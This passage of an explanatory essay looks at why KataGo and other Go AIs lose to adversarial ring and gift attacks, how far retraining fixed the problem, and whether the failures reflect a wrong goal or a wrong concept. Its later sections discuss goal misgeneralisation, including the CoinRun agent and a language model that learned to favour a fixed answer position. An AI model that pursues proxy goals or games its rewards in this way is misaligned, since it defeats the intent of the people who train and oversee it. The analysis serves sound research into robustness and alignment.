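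By the time of the Go Magic interview, Wu was saying that people were "not entirely sure" why networks misjudge rings, and offered another rule of thumb that fails there. An eye is false if the stones around it aren't properly joined, because the opponent can attack them separately and force the owner to fill it in. The rule is that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, however, the stones may be joined the long way round. The resulting shape, called the two-headed dragon, seems to have two false eyes but is alive. It confuses people at first too, though they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

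This false-eye rule makes a living ring look dead, whereas the programs Pelrine beat left a dying ring alone because they rated it as safe. The rule therefore can't replace overcounting as the explanation for the attack, though the same network could make both errors.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also compared activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer. They gave one version of KataGo a position with a closed ring and the same position with the ring broken. Then they gave a single ring position to that version and to a later one that had trained on rings.

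The same two or three channels stood out in both comparisons at layer 26, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Each layer holds 256 numbers for every point on the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the points. The difference was fainter when the ring really was alive, and it disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the edit changed nothing important. The network therefore responds internally to whether the ring is closed, and training on rings changes much the same part of it.

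But the two versions of KataGo had already begun to differ clearly by about layer 21, so the researchers say that layer 26 "may not be the root cause". The differences also covered the whole board, and their sign depended on whose turn it was. A count of liberties moving around a ring should show up mainly on the ring's own stones. A change across the whole board could instead reflect a changed forecast of who is winning, which would be an effect of the error rather than its cause.

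A stronger test would be to alter the activations and check whether the misjudgement went away. Du did something like this with Leela Zero for a tactic called the ladder, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. The chase works unless the defender already has a stone in its path. The network gave the chasing move a typical probability of 39.7% without such a stone and 3.4% with one. Du then copied the activations of a single channel in the first five blocks from boards with the stone to boards without it. That alone produced 79.9% of the change in the move's log probability.

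The same experiment on a ring would copy activations from a broken ring into a closed one. Du didn't attempt this and left liberty counting as an open problem. In the forum discussion, though, she guessed that it was "likely not that hard to get a rough idea" of why the attack works. No later study appears to have traced how KataGo or Leela Zero counts liberties or eyes. Wu's account fits the behaviour well but remains a hypothesis that has not been decisively tested.

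### Could the search be at fault?

In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, blames the way these programs combine the network's evaluations with search. He points out that people can work through a local fight and then revise their view of the whole board, whereas in these programs the results of the search don't change how the network evaluates the next position. If a ring looks safe and play stays elsewhere for long enough, the search never examines the ring closely.

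People can also deal with separate fights one at a time and add up the results. A simple search has to consider the order of moves across the whole board. If three fights don't affect each other and each has a fixed sequence of four moves, a person reads 12 moves, while the search has to consider 34,650 ways to interleave them.

This helps explain why KataGo still lost with a million visits, but not why rings matter. The search and the network are just as separate when the ring has a gap, and the network misjudges the closed ring even without search.

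The writer gwern, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, suspected a "horizon blindspot problem" instead. In this explanation, the attack delays the capture until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect, and the search gives the critical moves so little weight that it rarely explores them. Distance does matter, since the adversary beat deep search consistently only after it learned to close its traps several moves before the capture. But in the edited pairs, the groups have the same liberties and the same best moves whether or not the ring is closed, so distance can't explain the difference within each pair. Cohen and gwern may both be right about why the search fails to correct the mistake, while Wu's hypothesis is about what causes the mistake.

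### Do all good learners end up with the same concepts?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been certain that programs this strong would have a solid grasp of liberties and live groups, because Go has very few concepts and these are among the most basic. The essay therefore takes the ring attack as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that all good learners converge on the same concepts because the world, or here the game, favours them.

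One commenter argued that although endless possible concepts differ slightly from "tree", the hypothesis predicts that learners will tend to acquire "tree" itself. KataGo apparently learned a concept slightly different from "liberty", which the commenter called "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis. The two concepts match almost everywhere in normal play, but an amateur can exploit the remaining differences to win.

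Somebody else had the opposite intuition, that the adversary had found a natural concept of its own in the gaps KataGo's concepts had left. The essay's author wondered whether the point was that people can describe the attack in terms of live groups and races to capture. A win through a series of slightly odd moves, with no identifiable strategy, would have been worse for the hypothesis. But a describable attack is better evidence about the flaw than about whether KataGo has the right concept.

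Wu's answer was that there are two simple concepts here, and ordinary games contain hardly any data to tell them apart. The first is the size of a set:

L(G) = the number of different empty points next to the group G

The second is a running sum. Starting from any stone, add its empty neighbours to the sums that come back from the stones joined to it:

T(s, r) = e(s) + the total of T(t, s) over every stone t joined to s, except r

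Here e(s) is the number of empty points next to stone s, and r is the stone the count has just come from. Wu adds a penalty for an empty point that touches the group on more than one side, because it would otherwise be counted more than once. The worked example avoided this by assigning each liberty to one stone. On a branching group, the sum stops when it reaches the end of every branch. A ring has no end, so a network keeps adding until it runs out of layers.

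The set is neater mathematically, but the running sum takes less computation because it keeps no record of the stones and points already visited. With that record, it would give the same answer as the set. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected points and forget to record which ones it has visited. The code is shorter and works until the connections form a loop. Wu offered this explanation as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

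If Wu is right, the natural abstraction hypothesis needs to account for how hard a concept is for a particular kind of network to learn. A network can learn a slightly wrong concept because it is easier to build than the one that is simplest in theory. Another commenter thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and expected methods that make networks more robust to bring it closer. On Wu's account, that would take enough rings in the training games to make the harder rule worth learning.

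## Can the missing concept be trained in or supplied by hand?

KataGo's developers began putting rings into its training games in December 2022, and the results are evidence of whether the network learned why a surrounded ring can die. A person who understands this will save rings of any size, anywhere on the board, whatever stones are inside them. If the network has only memorised the rings it lost, it should stop losing those but keep losing others, so the training has to be tested with a kind of ring that wasn't in it.

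The other option is to write the concept into the program by hand. Go programmers had already tried both training and hand-coding to fix older weaknesses, including trouble with a tactic that every beginner learns.

### Ladders

The ladder, which Du studied in Leela Zero, is a diagonal chase. The attacker keeps cutting the fleeing group back to one liberty until it dies at the edge or reaches a friendly stone. Each move is practically forced, so a beginner can work out the ending by following the moves one at a time. Frank Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace, recalls Kageyama's advice in *Lessons in the Fundamentals of Go* that there is no clever shortcut for this, though learners always want one.

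Ladders were surprisingly hard for programs trained by self-play. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, learned ladders only much later in its training, although they are among the first things people learn. Facebook's program ELF OpenGo often mishandled them too, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), even though it won all 20 of its games against top professionals. A ladder has few branches, but it can run for dozens of moves, and one distant stone can decide whether it works. A search that spreads its visits over many candidate moves may stop well short of that stone.

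Ordinary code finds the stones that a ladder would capture and marks them in KataGo's input, along with marks for liberties, so the network did not have to learn ladders from scratch. Its skill with ladders is therefore poor evidence of what self-play can teach. Wu found that such hand-built inputs sped up learning noticeably, though they accounted for only a small part of KataGo's total gain in efficiency.

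This remedy works for ladders because a short, exact procedure can determine whether one works. A programmer could just as easily give the network the exact number of liberties for every group. But whether a large group is alive depends on how both sides would play on, which is what the network is meant to estimate. KataGo already had liberty marks and still lost its ring-shaped groups.

### One very hard problem

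Training can also target a weakness directly. Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a 1713 collection of Go problems, is reputed to be the hardest ever composed. It contains races between huge groups with no margin for error, and early choices whose effects can appear 100 moves later. In 2019 the strong programs, including KataGo, failed almost completely on it. Wu explained on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street that large-scale fights and unusual shapes were already known blind spots of otherwise superhuman programs. A large ring of stones in danger of capture involves both.

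Wu trained KataGo on this problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or variations on it, and the rest were ordinary games to preserve KataGo's general play. Wu gave KataGo starting positions but no answers. He also kept adjusting the points compensation to match the network's current estimate of a fair value, so that an error of a point or two could lose the game.

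By the end of the week, a difference of one liberty in the main fights was enough to change KataGo's judgements. It had rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found over years of study, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. With those moves, KataGo had White winning the problem by one or two points, whereas the best line people knew had Black winning by three.

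So a network of this type can learn to judge huge fights precisely if its training games contain enough of them. It is less clear whether KataGo learned anything general, because a network trained mostly on games from one problem can do well by learning that problem's particular shapes. KataGo still misjudged some variations badly, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. Wu did not report testing it on other composed problems, and ended by asking whether a more general remedy existed.

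### Adding rings to KataGo's games

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried a much milder repair, starting only 0.08% of its self-play games, or one in 1,250, from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Players online kept finding other kinds of ring, and as the developers added positions with those, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

This stopped the original adversary. It had won 97% of its games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, but it won none of 50 against the May 2023 network using only 32 visits. Even with almost no search, KataGo lost only 119 of 2,050 games.

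Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). Its win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games when the networks searched with 4,096 visits per move, and to 17.5% over 40 games when they used 100,000. It still captured rings of stones, but in a slightly different way.

KataGo probably learned more than a list of positions, since the original adversary's rings varied from game to game and KataGo came to handle nearly all of them. But what it learned did not cover a modest change in the attack. The researchers noted that the adversary now needed more computing for each gain in win rate, and thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical.

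### Three larger defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that hope in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). They attacked newer KataGo networks, which had trained on added positions for up to 1.4 years. They also took the 2022 network through nine rounds of attack and defence, and trained a new program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network.

The adversaries used 600 visits per move throughout. The last column compares the adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the victim's.

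| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
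| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

With 64 visits, the December 2023 network already plays better than the best humans, so it is still a superhuman program when it loses at 512 visits.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten this network. By May the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained an older ring adversary for 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won three-quarters of its games.

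Pelrine copied the large ring by hand and, on his third attempt, beat the December 2023 network playing with 4,096 visits. The ring that had originally beaten that network was harder to copy, taking him more than 20 attempts even with the network at 512 visits. The adversary had built nearly the same shape inside that ring every time. The researchers suspect that the added positions had made attacks with other shapes unreliable, and so that the repairs were narrowing the weakness without removing it.

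### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Positions can be added by hand only after somebody has found them. The nine-round defence removed that requirement by training the victim and an adversary in turn. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that adversary. The adversary then trained against the improved victim.

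Each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it still beat the earlier adversaries. The ninth adversary came after the last round of defence, so the final victim never trained against it. The victim lost most of their games at 4,096 visits.

All nine adversaries captured rings. They varied the ring's size and position, and most of all the group inside it, which was sometimes large, sometimes tiny and sometimes involved in a ko fight. These variations hardly matter to a person, because the same defence works against all of them. The group inside the ring has few liberties, and the victim only has to capture it before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues think an amateur would get this right almost every time.

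A separate adversary, which had not trained against any of the intermediate victims, found an odder version. It surrounded the ring with stones that the victim could have captured immediately, and it got the victim to link parts of the ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. It is normally secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner joins the stones at the other. When the adversary threatened to cut one of these joints, the victim joined the stones, which used up a liberty the ring couldn't spare. The adversary then captured the whole ring on its next turn. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the exposed stones instead. This version worked less well when the victim searched more, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

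The victims seem to have kept their old rule for judging groups and learned a growing set of exceptions to it. We would expect this if they had memorised cases and generalised somewhat around each one. It counts against the idea that KataGo needed only a handful of examples to complete its concept of a safe group.

The nine-round defence leaves open whether more training would work. The victim had trained for nearly 12 billion steps before the defence began, but it trained for only 256 million more over the nine rounds, at a tenth of KataGo's usual learning rate. Wu used the full rate when training KataGo on the *Hatsuyoron* problem. Training the adversaries also took 18 times as much computing as training the victims, which limited how many kinds of ring the victims could train against. A network whose games included many kinds of ring from the start might learn a different rule, but the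 researchers didn't train one.

### The gift

The gift attack relies on superko rather than a ring. Superko forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

Suppose a white stone has an empty point on each side, A and B. White adds a stone at A, which makes a pair whose last liberty is B. Black plays at B and captures the pair. White could normally retake Black's new stone by playing where the first white stone stood, but that would restore the board to its position before White played at A. Superko forbids this, so White loses two stones and captures none in return. In the positions the adversary sets up, the capture also revives a dead black group, so White loses the game.

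KataGo repeatedly made this gift, although it had trained under superko rules and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule. As with the liberty marks, including the relevant fact in the input did not ensure that the network used it correctly.

A program that lacks the general idea of a safe group should have weaknesses unrelated to rings, so the gift gives Russell's main claim some support, though limited. Tseng and colleagues started two of their adversaries from an early version that did not yet rely on rings, hoping to find different attacks. One found the gift, but the other found the bamboo joints, another ring attack. The gift also stops working much sooner as search increases. Pelrine managed it by hand only against KataGo without search, and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits.

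He thinks the two attacks depend on the search in different ways. The gift attack works only if KataGo searches the local position closely enough to rate the gift highly, but not closely enough to find Black's reply. The ring attack works better the less KataGo searches the area, and the capture can be almost any number of moves away.

### A network without convolution

Wu's explanation of the ring error relies on the way a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. A transformer has no such restriction. The one that Tseng and colleagues trained divides the board into squares of two points by two, and in each layer every square can take in information directly from every other. If the error came from passing information step by step, this network should not have made it.

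The transformer received the same inputs as KataGo and learned only from its own games. With 65,536 visits it reached ninth place on the KGS server, and it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other largely because it misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed it until the developers added positions from that opening to its training.

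The transformer also misjudged rings. The original adversary had never played against a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The further training alone used almost three-quarters as much computing as the transformer's own training. But Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a ring, again at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat.

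The researchers also built two positions on an 11 by 11 board that differ by one stone. The first contains a closed ring and Black is winning, but the transformer with 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the closed-ring position correctly too.

The error therefore doesn't require convolution, which rules out the most specific part of Wu's account. The more general part could still hold, because ordinary games contain very little to distinguish the correct rule from a simpler one that fails on rings, and a transformer can learn a simpler rule too, whether or not it involves a running sum. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the error, but they don't rule out a problem with deep learning in general, and they say a much deeper transformer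 might do better. They also note that another team's hybrid of the two designs was more robust against rings than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

The transformer's weakness appeared early in training and grew as its play improved. The same happened in a small convolutional network trained for comparison. The networks seem to have been settling on a rule that worked well in their own games but was wrong about rings. If they had been slowly learning the right concept, the weakness should have shrunk.

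### KataGo in 2026

Shin Jin-seo played ordinary Go in his July 2026 match against KataGo. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer, told Lantz in August that the ring weakness was "not at all part of how Shin Jinseo won these games". Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

The two-stone handicap was worth about 18.5 points at the start of the deciding game, according to 信報財經新聞, so Shin gave back only seven points. Morse thinks Shin gave up some of those deliberately to keep the position simple. The conditions also favoured Shin. KataGo had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse says the organisers had also turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

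In the second game Shin chose the Flying Dagger, which settles a large part of the board early. In training, KataGo had learned to predict complications there, but Shin had memorised the correct replies, many of them from KataGo.

Pelrine beat KataGo without a handicap years before Shin, whom PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the first human to defeat it. The two won in nearly opposite ways. According to the Chinese report, when an AI leaves an unsettled group alone, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready, but Pelrine won by assuming that KataGo had none.

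Morse says of trying the ring attack on KataGo now that "it's not going to work", because the developers have trained it on the obvious forms. That fits the earlier pattern, in which each known version of the attack soon stopped working. But this is a teacher's judgement, not a measurement. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger, stronger design that month, which they did not test. Nobody seems to have published an attack on a later network. A player who copies Pelrine's old games would probably fail today, but a newly trained adversary might still find a ring that works.

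### Are these ordinary mistakes?

Morse finds such weaknesses "kind of boring" because KataGo, though a very good Go player, makes mistakes like every other player, and anyone who looks for them will find them. In commentaries, Shin has pointed out moves where KataGo's recommendation was wrong. Morse believes KataGo misjudges many more patterns, most of them too obscure for people to grasp easily. The ring became famous because people could understand it. Any such weakness lasts only until the developers train on it.

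People notice a missing beginner's concept only when the failure is simple enough to describe. KataGo's mistake with ring-shaped groups may therefore be unusual among its errors, and it's risky to treat it as typical of how the program judges groups.

But KataGo's mistakes in ring games are much larger than its ordinary ones. Morse says the ordinary ones lose a fraction of a point each, and is confident that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than 14 points. That estimate assumes the perfect player doesn't know where KataGo goes wrong, so it doesn't cover ring games. KataGo has lost those by more than 80 points, through errors that Pelrine thinks a near-beginner might have avoided.

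A strong human who loses a ring this way learns something about rings in general. KataGo trained on ring positions for 17 months and still lost three games in four to an adversary that had learned to make the ring bigger. Morse is right that each version of the attack soon stops working, but as of May 2024 no repair had removed the ring weakness itself.

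## Did the programs have the wrong goal or the wrong concept?

Adding examples of rings to KataGo's training could correct the program whether it misjudged rings or had learned to pursue something other than winning. So the repairs don't show which fault it had.

A system has the wrong goal if it competently pursues something unintended, and the wrong concept if it pursues the intended goal but misjudges the position. Either fault can cause a loss, so losses alone don't show which one a system has.

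### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of a different goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. But the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the end required the same moves in every level.

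The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The gap may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

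A little variety in training prevented much of this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level.

The agent might have learned to run to the end of the level, or to head for the wall there. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent also had a critic, an output that predicts future reward much as KataGo's value prediction forecasts the result of a game. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on its predictions. So the critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

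The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin agent to explain how an AI system can acquire the wrong goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the known examples are mild and many rely on very simple systems. In another of Langosco's games, an agent rewarded only for opening chests collected more keys than it could use. When asked whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, the language model GPT-4o said no. That is weak evidence, since a model can describe a good strategy and still learn a bad one from its rewards. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to favour that position.

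### What counts as competent pursuit?

A program that wanders about at random is not pursuing anything. To exclude such cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. In one, the system is an agent that chooses its moves to serve some goal R. In the other, it is a device d that follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

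p_agent(τ) = the sum over all goals R of p(τ given R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = the sum over all devices d of p(τ given d) × η(d)

Here η is how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. A system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is on average the larger of the two.

The researchers tested this on paths they had constructed in a 20 by 20 grid. When the path led to the place where the goal used to be, the agent explanation received a probability of 99.99%. When the path wandered from an unfamiliar starting point, the probability was about 7%. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and Go is far too large for it.

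Shah and colleagues use a looser definition with one extra condition. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little further training or prompting would make it do the task well. They don't require it to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

One of their examples shows why the condition matters. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and scored far worse than random play, even though it could observe its own falling score. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure suggests that the agent had a goal,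 because it was still acting skilfully.

Goals can also be partly wrong. In another game, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes ended after 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always still around. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, though less persistently than an agent whose only goal was to collect shields would have.

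### How rare is too rare?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have exactly the same best policies throughout it. Self-play in Go was probably never ambiguous in that strict sense, because the outcomes of a few games depended on a ring of stones.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies nearly ambiguous training, in which a proxy goal works as well as the intended goal in most levels. Suppose the return in each level runs from 0 to 1, and only a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible,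 and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy.

Researchers tested this with a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the levels. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1% of the levels was enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese. The researchers also checked that the mice that failed to learn this weren't just lost, and found that they scored highly on reaching the corner or dish when the cheese was elsewhere.

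As a remedy, they tested training more often on levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often. In the corner maze, this corrected the mouse when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner. It worked less well when such levels were rarer, or when the program estimated regret badly.

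Wu estimates that a large ring is in real danger in under 0.1% of games, far below the levels at which ordinary training worked in the mazes. So it would not be surprising if self-play had left KataGo with a proxy for winning. But the same rarity could also have left it with a faulty rule for judging groups, so it doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

A better sign of a goal is that it organises many different choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, or first one shape and then another. They then offered each agent every pair from 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never encountered, and ran each pair 100 times. They gave every object a score s for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

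1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs that the researchers had held back. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Nothing in the training had required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, but they did. A comparable test of KataGo would look for something that it regularly preferred to winning.

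Consistent mistakes are not enough to show that a program has the wrong goal, because a faulty concept would produce them too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into a systematic part and a random part, to ask whether the model fails by pursuing an unintended goal or by acting incoherently. KataGo's errors with rings are largely systematic, since even a billion visits did not correct them in the positions tested.

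*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical and argues that networks don't encode goals in any recognisable form. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks each learned one of two tasks, and a classifier trained on their weights could not identify which one. But the networks were linear and the tasks were simple sorting problems, so it is hard to draw conclusions about a program that plans and acts.

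### Winning by passing

The best candidate for a different goal in Go is the trick Wang and colleagues found before the ring attack. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It secured one corner and left a few hopeless stones scattered in the large area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

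It was ahead because of how Tromp-Taylor rules score the board. Each player gets a point for every stone of their colour still on the board, and for every empty point in a region that borders only their stones. An empty region that borders both colours counts for nobody. Human players remove dead stones before counting, and if they disagree about which stones are dead, they can play on to settle it.

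Suppose White has 40 stones on the board, Black holds a corner worth 51 points, and six dead black stones lie scattered in White's area. The other 264 points are empty and connected to each other. With the 6.5 points that White receives for moving second, the scores are:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| After removing dead stones | 316.5 | 51 |
| Tromp-Taylor, with dead stones left on | 46.5 | 57 |

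The six stones cost White all 264 empty points, and Black wins by 10.5.

Wang and colleagues used a slightly gentler version. It automatically removes stones from areas surrounded by groups that the opponent could not capture even if the groups' owner passed every turn. A wall around a huge open space doesn't usually meet that standard, so KataGo still lost.

Any Go player would say that KataGo had won on such a board. KataGo was right to treat the scattered stones as dead. People also dislike playing a program that keeps going to capture every dead stone after the game is effectively over. So some people suspected that KataGo had learned to pass as people do, or that its settings made it do so, and that the researchers had beaten it on a technicality.

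Wang and colleagues reject this explanation. KataGo has options that make it pass more like a person, but the researchers had switched them off. The network also receives the rules in use as part of its input. Wu estimated that games under this version of the rules made up a few percent of the training games, or as much as 20% ignoring small differences between rule sets. Every rule set that KataGo supports scores the board automatically, so its training never relied on an opponent agreeing to remove stones.

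The blunder was also easy to avoid, because KataGo could have kept playing until it had captured the scattered stones. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a player loses nothing by putting a stone in their own area, since an intersection there counts the same whether it is empty or occupied. A habit of passing early makes more sense under Japanese rules, where each unnecessary stone in a player's own territory lowers their score by a point. KataGo had also trained on scoring of that kind.

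KataGo's results with search are more informative. Searching with only eight visits a move cut the adversary's win rate to 15%, although the rate was 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search in full. If KataGo had been playing to win under human scoring, looking ahead to the result under computer scoring would have given it no reason to change its move, because it was already winning by its own standard. The complete program seems to have been playing for the official result, using a network whose initial judgment was wrong.

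The network by itself is harder to classify. It passed where a good player would pass under human scoring, so it competently pursued a recognisable but unintended goal, which may be enough to meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. But the pass could equally have been a habit from self-play, where passing at that stage was usually harmless. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing the network in positions where human scoring favours a move other than a pass, to see whether it still plays as a good player would under those rules.

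In either case, the passing attack doesn't support Russell's claim that the programs lack the concept of a dead group, because it depended on KataGo recognising dead stones. Wang and colleagues stopped the attack without changing how KataGo judged groups. They prohibited KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside completely safe territory, and it then won all 1,000 games against this adversary. The restriction weakened it only slightly. Without search, the restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original. The ring attack beat both versions, and its wins can't be disputed over scoring because the adversary captures the stones.

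### Winning by half a point

Late in games it was winning, AlphaGo often played "slack" moves that puzzled commentators by giving away points for no visible reason. It did so because it maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin of victory.

Suppose one move gives a 96% chance of winning, typically by 19 points, and another gives a 98% chance, typically by one point. AlphaGo would play the second. Most human players would be tempted by the first, but AlphaGo's choice fits the rules of Go better, because a larger margin earns nothing. People still have reason to seek a big lead, since they can't estimate their chances to within two percentage points and the lead protects them if they later make a mistake.

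KataGo is closer to the human habit, because Wu gave it a small bonus for the margin. If a win by 19 points is worth 1.2, a narrow win 1 and any loss −1, the two moves come out as

0.96 × 1.2 − 0.04 × 1 = 1.11

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.96

and KataGo would play the first. (This is a simplification, since the size of the bonus depends on the expected score.) KataGo's goal therefore differs slightly from the one in the rules, but this isn't goal misgeneralization. Wu chose the reward deliberately, and the program pursues it.

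Slackness does not explain the ring failure. A program that is far ahead can lose some stones and still win, but KataGo needed the ring to win, and in the game that Pelrine analysed it could have saved the ring without giving up its lead. A program whose only goal was to win should have defended, and the bonus gave KataGo an extra reason to do so.

### What was KataGo pursuing while the ring died?

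If KataGo had a different goal in these games, its moves should have served that goal well, but it is hard to find a goal that they served. A preference for big connected groups or for a large margin would have led it to protect the ring, which was often its biggest group. If it had valued territory elsewhere more than winning, it should still have predicted that it was going to lose.

KataGo predicted a win until shortly before its group was captured. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as confident "even many moves after it has irreversibly lost". We would expect this from a program that was playing to win but did not detect the danger. More search also helped KataGo, as we would expect if it had misjudged the group.

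CoinRun weakens the argument that this is a clear case of a faulty concept with the goal intact. The coin agent's critic also made a false forecast, predicting a high reward at the end wall when the coin was somewhere else. If a false forecast showed that the goal was intact, we would have to say that the coin agent wanted the coin and was mistaken about where to find it, even though it is the standard example of an agent that learned a different goal.

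The late correction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the difference between the two programs may only reflect which situations their training covered. KataGo's training included many captures, so it is unsurprising that it could recognise one about to happen. The coin agent's critic was trained only on levels with the coin at the end. With enough levels that had the coin elsewhere, it would presumably have learned to correct its forecast as well.

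An agent's forecasts can also be a poor guide to the goal behind its moves. In CoinRun, the critic favoured the wall while the agent ran through it. Without search, KataGo's policy alone chooses the move, so a high value prediction doesn't prove that the policy is aiming to win. With search this matters less, because the value predictions help to decide which move KataGo plays.

### Can a learned evaluator separate them at all?

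A more basic objection is that goal and concept may be two descriptions of the same mistake. A planner that weighs its options can be thought of as computing

value of a move = the sum over outcomes of (chance of the outcome × worth of the outcome)

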